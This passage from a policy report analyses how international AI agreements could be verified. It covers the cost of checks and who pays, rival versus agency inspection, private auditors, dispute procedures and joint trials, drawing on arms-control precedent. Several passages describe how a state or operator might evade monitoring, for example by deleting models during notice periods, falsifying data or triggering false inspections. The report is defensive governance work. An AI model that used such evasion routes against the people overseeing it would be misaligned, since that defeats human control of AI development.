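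Whether an arms agreement is cheap depends on what would happen without it. The Pentagon estimated that carrying out New START would cost between $880 million and $1.17 billion over ten years, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Quote of the Day* (2012). Most of this was for removing or converting weapons, and inspections were a small part. The Arms Control Association's *CBO Report Strengthens Case for New START Extension* cites an estimate that returning to the higher limits of an earlier treaty could cost as much as $439 billion, plus $28 billion a year. But the Congressional Budget Office (2020) also found that putting more warheads on existing missiles, up to a lower limit, would cost the Pentagon only about $100 million. New START was not cheap compared with that option, though a rival's response could have made that option expensive too.

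Verification can also cost a lot while changing little. For 15 years, the United States and the Soviet Union limited the size of their underground nuclear tests without any formal checks. They then ratified two treaties that kept the same limit but added elaborate verification, which would cost both countries millions of extra dollars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Nuclear Treaties Have Downside* (1991).

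For AI, the assumption still seems reasonable between states. Even retrofitting every frontier chip at the 10% limit would cost $81 billion, only 3% of the $2.7 trillion the world spent on its armed forces in 2016.

The costs are harder to justify for a company whose competitors are outside the agreement. An audit at the strictest levels that Brundage and colleagues describe would cost several million dollars a year, or roughly 0.01% of what Anthropic now spends on compute. But if verification reduced the performance of all of Anthropic's computing by 3%, it would waste about $1.2 billion a year, while those competitors would lose nothing. The company would also get little of the benefit from avoiding an arms race, which goes mainly to governments and the public.

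Export controls are a useful precedent, because they also bind some companies and not their foreign competitors. Krass estimated that running the American system cost the government a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The controls meant to stop the spread of weapons probably cost industry between $1 billion and $10 billion a year, mostly in lost sales. These figures are very uncertain, and companies have a reason to exaggerate their losses. Still, they suggest that a system that is cheap for a government to run can be expensive for the companies under it. An AI agreement would avoid much of the cost to companies if it covered all the leading ones in every participating country.

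### What more assurance costs

The cost of random checks depends mainly on how rare a violation the inspecting party wants to catch, since violations a tenth as common take ten times as many checks to find. The price per check varies widely, as the table shows. Solberg estimated the cost of a cryptographic proof of one AI response at 6.4 cents, while an American inspection of a missile base under the INF Treaty cost about $60,000.

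| Share of jobs that are violations | Checks for a 95% chance of detection | Cost at 6.4 cents each | Cost at $60,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | $19 | $18 million |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | $192 | $180 million |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | $1,920 | $1.8 billion |

Automated checks can meet a strict standard affordably once the equipment is in place, but human visits soon become too expensive. Greater confidence costs less than greater sensitivity. Raising the chance of detection from 95% to 99.5% makes a miss ten times less likely but takes only 77% more checks.

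The cost of searching for a single hidden site, by contrast, depends on how many places it could be. If a small cluster is in one of 200,000 buildings, inspectors have to visit 190,000 for a 95% chance of finding it. At $60,000 a visit, this would cost $11.4 billion. Local inspectors might do it for $1,000 a visit, but that would still cost $190 million. If intelligence narrowed the search to 100 buildings, 95 visits at the higher price would cost $5.7 million.

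Money for finding hidden sites is better spent on intelligence than on random visits, though the cost of intelligence is hard to estimate. Krass assumed that arms control took up at most a tenth of the budgets of three American intelligence agencies, or about $1 billion a year. That was as much as all other arms control costs combined. During the Cold War, officials treated this intelligence work as free because the satellites already existed for military reasons. But a single new imaging satellite could cost more than the IAEA spends on verification in several years. In 1990, the Congressional Budget Office put the price of one type at around $1.5 billion.

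### Who should pay?

Under the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other with cameras, the inspecting country paid most of each flight's cost. This gives inspectors a reason not to waste visits. It would suit the United States and China, which could both afford to check each other, but smaller countries would have to rely on what those two chose to share.

The IAEA and the OPCW share costs among their members. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) starts from each country's share of the United Nations budget, with the largest contributor at 25%. Some members pay only 88% of their standard share for nuclear verification, under a discount that the agency is phasing out, and 32 others make up the difference. If an AI agreement used this system, countries with no large data centers would help pay for inspections in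 countries that do. They might accept this if they feared the risks enough, but they would probably want a say in the inspections.

Shared budgets are also slow to grow. The IAEA's members froze its budget for 2026, rejecting an increase to match rising prices, although the agency has more nuclear material to check. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* acknowledges that this work will probably need more money. The OPCW has asked 32 member states to pay overdue contributions. A frozen budget would be worse for AI verification. If the number of chips doubled every year, the money available per chip would fall by three quarters in two years. This would hardly affect random checks, but it would make it harder to install and guard the equipment.

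Another option is to charge the inspected party. States that have chemical weapons to destroy reimburse the OPCW for verifying the destruction, and these payments should total about €250,000 in 2026. The United States did the opposite after the Cold War, spending about $400 million a year to help former Soviet republics dismantle their weapons. Krass thought this was probably the most cost-effective investment in American security at the time. Persuading Congress to pay for equipment in Chinese data centers would be much harder, even if it made Americans safer.

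Companies could also pay, as the six American companies that have promised to hire auditors will. Small companies would need some protection, because an inspection takes up a larger share of their staff and money. When the United States was preparing for chemical inspections, estimates of what each visit would cost a plant ranged from $10,000 to $500,000. Krass describes proposals to spread the burden through government subsidies, an industry fund and a kind of inspection insurance. Baker and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes, philanthropists and the American defense research agency DARPA fund the research that has to come before any inspections.

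An agreement could also require owners to pay a fee for each chip they register. If all 20.2 million chips were registered, an annual fee of $10 per chip would raise about $200 million, roughly the IAEA's budget for verification. The fee would be tiny compared with the $17,520 that a chip could earn in a year at $2 an hour. Compensating owners for a 3% loss of performance would cost about $526 per chip a year, over fifty times the fee. Companies would probably have to bear most of that loss themselves, and they are more likely to accept it if their competitors must bear it too.

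## Who would run the system, and how would disputes be settled?

Verification requires someone to enter the data centers, judge the evidence and decide whether the inspected party has broken its promise. Two rivals could inspect each other, set up an international agency, rely on each other's national regulators or use private auditors. The last three rows of the table are rough judgments about how each option would work for AI.

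| | Rivals inspect each other | International agency | National regulators | Private auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Officials from the rival state | Staff from many countries | Each state's own officials | A firm that the company hires |
| Who judges the evidence | Each government, for itself | The staff, then a council of member states | The regulator, though the rival may not believe it | The auditor |
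| Who can block a finding | Nobody, but the accused state can reject it | Member states with enough votes | The regulator's own government | The company, if its contract lets it edit the report |
| Effectiveness | Good at declared sites | Good, if the council acts | Good against companies, poor against the state | Depends on access, poor against the state |
| Cost | Low for two states, high for many | High at first, but shared | Low where regulators already exist | Low for governments |
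| Intrusiveness | High | Medium | Low for the state | Low for the state |

### Rivals, agencies and regulators

Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, kept monitors at each other's missile plants for thirteen years. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari compared 99 verification mechanisms from 33 treaties in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* International bodies carried out the inspections in 47% of the mechanisms in multilateral treaties, while the parties to bilateral treaties nearly always inspected each other. This is probably because two states need only one arrangement for mutual inspection, while 15 states would need 105, one for every pair. These figures reflect what negotiators chose and don't measure which inspectors caught more violations.

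When rivals inspect each other, no outsider can block a finding, but the rivals have to settle disagreements themselves. The US-Soviet treaties left this to consultative commissions, where officials from both sides met in private. In 1973, American intelligence noticed new Soviet silos that might have been for forbidden missiles. Soviet officials said in the commission that the silos were launch-control centers, and later intelligence convinced the Americans that this was true.

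A commission is much less useful when the two sides have stopped cooperating. The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019 after its commission failed to resolve accusations from both sides. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) concludes that states should raise concerns early and confidentially, because public accusations make positions harder to change. That is good advice for misunderstandings, but private talks also give a state that is cheating time to finish the violation. A commission for AI would therefore need deadlines for these talks. It would also need the power to update technical rules without a new treaty, as the New START commission could, because a compute threshold can go out of date within a year.

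An international agency's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated than those of national inspectors. Agencies also invest more in permanent equipment. In the data that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, agencies used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as national inspectors did. But an agency would struggle to hire AI experts, because inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000–130,000 a year, whereas a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

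Member states still decide what happens after the staff report a problem. In 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two suspicious sites in North Korea, partly because of American satellite pictures. North Korea refused, and the agency's board could only refer the matter to the UN Security Council. In a dispute about AI, the United States and China would each have a veto there.

Harack and colleagues consider international agencies most valuable when three or more states have to cooperate closely, though they take no position on whether AI needs one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. In such a coalition, the two leaders could inspect each other while an agency inspects the other members.

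Using national regulators would expose the fewest state secrets, because no foreign inspector would need to enter a data center. Harack and colleagues describe two ways to get other countries to accept the regulators' work. An international body could check whether each country has put the agreed standards into law, as happens in civil aviation. Or countries could send experts to review each other's regulatory systems, as they do to combat money laundering. Inspected parties will probably prefer to deal with their own regulators, while inspecting parties will want to see the evidence themselves.

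Some of the regulators already exist. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that oversight bodies in the EU, the United States and China conduct safety audits. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), California's frontier AI law lets companies design their own safety practices but gives government bodies the power to verify their claims about those practices.

A rival would still doubt that these regulators would report their own government. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a forum post about how AI treaties might fail, warns that such regulators can lack the independence or power to uphold even national law. It calls full independence unrealistic in China, but cites Chinese civil nuclear power as an example of competent regulation. In that case, though, IAEA inspectors work alongside the Chinese regulators. Beijing would have similar doubts about American regulators if the suspected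 project belonged to the Pentagon. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the two countries would check each other's domestic enforcement.

Mutual recognition works in aviation because governments don't want their own airlines' planes to crash. In an AI agreement, the government may cheat. National regulators are therefore a sensible choice to oversee limits on companies, but a poor choice to oversee limits on armed forces and intelligence agencies.

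### Demanding an inspection

Under the chemical weapons treaty, in force since 1997, any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any site in another member's territory, including undeclared sites. The accused state may not refuse. The OPCW's council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote to do so within 12 hours.

Under managed access, the host can protect its secrets by covering equipment, removing sensitive papers, logging off computers and limiting inspectors to some of the rooms, which they choose at random. If the host withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance another way.

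No state has requested one of these "challenge inspections", although the United States has accused Russia of violating the treaty. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that they go unused when the suspected violator has a powerful patron. The patron would struggle to win a vote to block an inspection, but it could still punish the accuser in other ways. The accuser may also have to reveal how it learned about the site, and could face a retaliatory demand to inspect its own sites. An inspection that found nothing would also make the accused state look innocent.

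The last risk is considerable because the host gets time to prepare. It receives at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach the country, and can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site. That may be too little time to remove every trace of a chemical plant, but deleting a model takes minutes. An AI agreement would therefore need records the operator cannot erase, such as the hashes that network taps send to the other side.

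Managed access also has to work differently in a data center. Inspectors could count chips and trace cables while the operator covered everything else. But logging off the computers would hide the work the inspectors came to check. They would need something like Cankaya's sealed room to examine that work without seeing its content.

### Inspections that start automatically

Andersson Sundén and colleagues don't want inspections to depend on one state accusing another. Their proposal came out of a research workshop at Uppsala University in April 2026. A new treaty organization would run a Global AI Monitoring Network, which would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, along with measurements that operators send voluntarily. An anomaly in computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection. States could still request inspections, and inspectors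 would also visit the most important sites routinely.

Triggering inspections automatically could strengthen deterrence considerably. Suppose that monitors notice 90% of violations, governments are willing to request an inspection in 30% of those cases, and an inspection proves the violation 70% of the time. A cheater then faces a 19% chance of exposure, so the penalty must be more than five times the gain to deter cheating. If every anomaly triggers an inspection, the chance rises to 63%, and a penalty of 1.6 times the gain is enough.

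But the proposal leaves the trigger's sensitivity to later work. Inspectors would visit many innocent sites if the trigger were too sensitive and miss small training runs if it were not sensitive enough. Governments would argue about this setting instead of about accusations. A state could also abuse the system by sending a rival's cloud service enough unusual requests to trigger an inspection.

The inspected state could falsify much of this data, and a hidden data center would not send voluntary measurements. Even if an inspection were triggered automatically, a powerful state could refuse entry, and the other members would then have to confront it just as they would after an accusation. The proposal would work best for declared data centers in countries that generally want to comply. Andersson Sundén and colleagues deliberately do not address whether the United States and China would accept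 such a treaty.

### The auditors due by 31 December

The United States is trying private auditors first, under the White House Accord of September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The six companies that signed it have since agreed on dates, as Stan reports:

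| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have a committee of independent board members review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

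These commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish. They also don't specify which models, records or employees the auditors may see, so access will probably depend on each company's contract. An auditor might see as much as METR saw at Anthropic, or only a finished model. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI assurance, argues that tests of a model's behavior cannot verify the safety claims that regulators now require.

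Even a thorough audit would give China little assurance. The company chooses the auditor and can presumably replace it. The auditor may be unable to report a secret government project, and American law may forbid it to share its findings with a foreign state. Chinese officials would also notice that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed on the deadlines with the companies.

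The audits would be more useful abroad if the companies chose from a list of auditors that both governments had approved, and if each auditor published what it had asked to see and what the company had refused. The auditor could also give both governments a hash of its evidence, in case of a later dispute. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong supports a similar approach, in which outsiders can repeat the tests and the developer isn't the only one keeping the records.

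For now, the accord is mainly a chance to learn how auditors work inside AI companies. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. But according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding. Binding rules could guarantee auditors access, though a foreign government would still have to trust American enforcement.

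### What should happen after an alarm

Suppose inspectors recompute an answer from the example data center and get a different result from the one the operator recorded. The cause could be a broken chip, a false declaration or a hidden training run. A workable procedure would gradually reveal more, and only as long as the cause remained unclear:

1. **Technical check.** Both sides repeat the computation on different machines. Engineers look for faulty hardware, the wrong software version or a mistake in the records. This could take hours, and the inspecting party would learn nothing except whether the mismatch remained.
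2. **Wider disclosure.** The operator puts more traffic and logs into the sealed room. If these don't explain the mismatch, specialists from both sides examine the servers under managed access. The operator may suggest a less revealing way to answer the same question.
3. **Finding.** A joint commission or an agreed panel decides whether there was a violation. It can also declare the case unresolved.
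4. **Response.** The other side takes steps that the parties agreed on beforehand, according to how serious the violation is.

In his proposal for a US-China agreement, Daley assigns the early steps to a technical secretariat that both countries govern. It would compare records of chip use with lists of chips and request managed access when the two didn't match. For sensitive questions, he suggests a panel that both sides trust. The panel would keep its methods secret but publish its conclusions and how uncertain they are.

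The parties would have to decide in advance what happens when the operator refuses to disclose more. If refusal has no consequences, every cheater will refuse. If refusal automatically counts as a violation, a rival could use alarms to force access to military projects. A reasonable compromise would be to let the operator reject one method of inspection but require it to offer another within a few days. If the operator offered nothing, the other side could begin a limited response.

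The third step is the most likely to get stuck. A commission of two rivals can reach a finding only if the accused state agrees. Adding neutral members would let a majority decide, but neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept being outvoted on a matter of national security. The "unresolved" category may therefore be the most important, because it lets the accusing state respond without a finding in its favor.

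Disputes also need to be settled quickly. Under the chemical weapons treaty's rules, it can take five days to get from notice to entry, three and a half for the inspection, and another 30 for the final report. If monitors noticed a suspicious training run on day 30, a process this long would produce its report around day 69. By then a 60-day run would be over, though a 90-day run would still be under way.

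The parties could solve much of this problem by pausing the disputed job until the second step was complete. At $2 per chip-hour, pausing a job on 500 chips for a week would cost $168,000. The inspecting party could pay this if the alarm was false, which would discourage it from raising alarms to slow a competitor. Pausing a run on 32,000 chips would cost almost $11 million a week, so the parties would want stronger evidence before pausing one that large.

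Koopmanschap and Barten explain how to detect violations but not how to respond to them. Daley suggests graduated measures, such as stricter inspections or suspending access to the other country's market. The injured side could also exceed the agreed limits by as much as the violator had. This would remove the violator's advantage without ending the agreement, but it would increase the activity the agreement was meant to restrain.

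Harack and colleagues describe a more direct response, in which chips need regularly renewed licenses to keep working. If the inspecting party controlled the licenses, it could stop a violator's chips by refusing to renew them. But each country would be giving its rival power over its own computers. The parties could divide control among several states, but if all of them had to approve each renewal, any one could stop the chips. If a majority were enough, a country would have to worry about its rival's allies.

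The US and China could use their new incident channel to ask each other the first questions after an alarm. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the proposal covered AI incidents that threaten national security. A reporting channel is not enough, though. Harack and colleagues point out that states have failed to report consistently during major health emergencies, despite agreeing to share information through the World Health Organization.

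### Testing the methods together before a treaty

A dispute procedure is much easier to agree on if both sides already trust the instruments. In 1976, scientists from many countries formed the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how to detect nuclear tests. Countries exchanged seismic data in three large trials the group held in 1984, 1991 and 1995. Negotiators then used the group's work in the comprehensive test ban treaty of 1996.

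The group showed that scientists from rival states can develop a verification system before their governments agree on a treaty. But technical agreement has not been enough to bring the treaty into force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it. The group took two decades, and Daley thinks AI needs much shorter rounds of testing. These rounds could begin as unofficial exercises or separate national ones.

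The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 was faster. That August, Soviet scientists helped measure an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and in September Americans helped measure a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The Americans favored placing a cable in a hole near the bomb and measuring how fast the shock wave crushed it, which showed how strong the explosion was. The Soviet side preferred seismographs, which were less intrusive. The experiment let both countries compare the methods on the same explosions. In June 1990, they signed new verification rules for their two treaties limiting underground explosions.

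Amodo Design names this experiment as an inspiration for its work. An AI version could use two small clusters, one in each country, running a public model that contains no secrets. Both sides would attach their instruments, and the host would sometimes try to hide an extra training run. The two sides could count missed violations and false alarms, and ask a separate team how much it had learned about the host from the data. The results would supply some of the error rates that current proposals lack. But a small trial would provide little evidence about hidden sites, or about attacks that a state was saving for a real agreement.

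American and Chinese researchers have begun to discuss such work. Shih, Song and colleagues published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* on 24 November 2026, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The paper explains how to turn broad goals for governing AI into specific claims that another country can check. It describes three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. These seem to correspond roughly to auditors and inspectors, cryptographic evidence, and equipment in data centers.

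Shih and colleagues say that these mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and contact with public authorities and industry. The paper is good evidence that Chinese and Western researchers can agree on what to study, but it doesn't commit their governments to anything.

Harack and colleagues estimate that a "crash program" could provide politically workable verification for a few key data centers in about a year. A more robust system covering more chips would take one to three years of intense work. Devices outside the chips might take only several months to design, build and install. These estimates depend on serious political effort and cover the technology more than the institutions. Negotiations over who may enter a military data center could easily take longer.

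Joint trials could start before those negotiations finish. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes build technical capacity together. A trial on two small clusters would not need a treaty or an international inspectorate, so even an administration that rejects global governance of AI might accept it.
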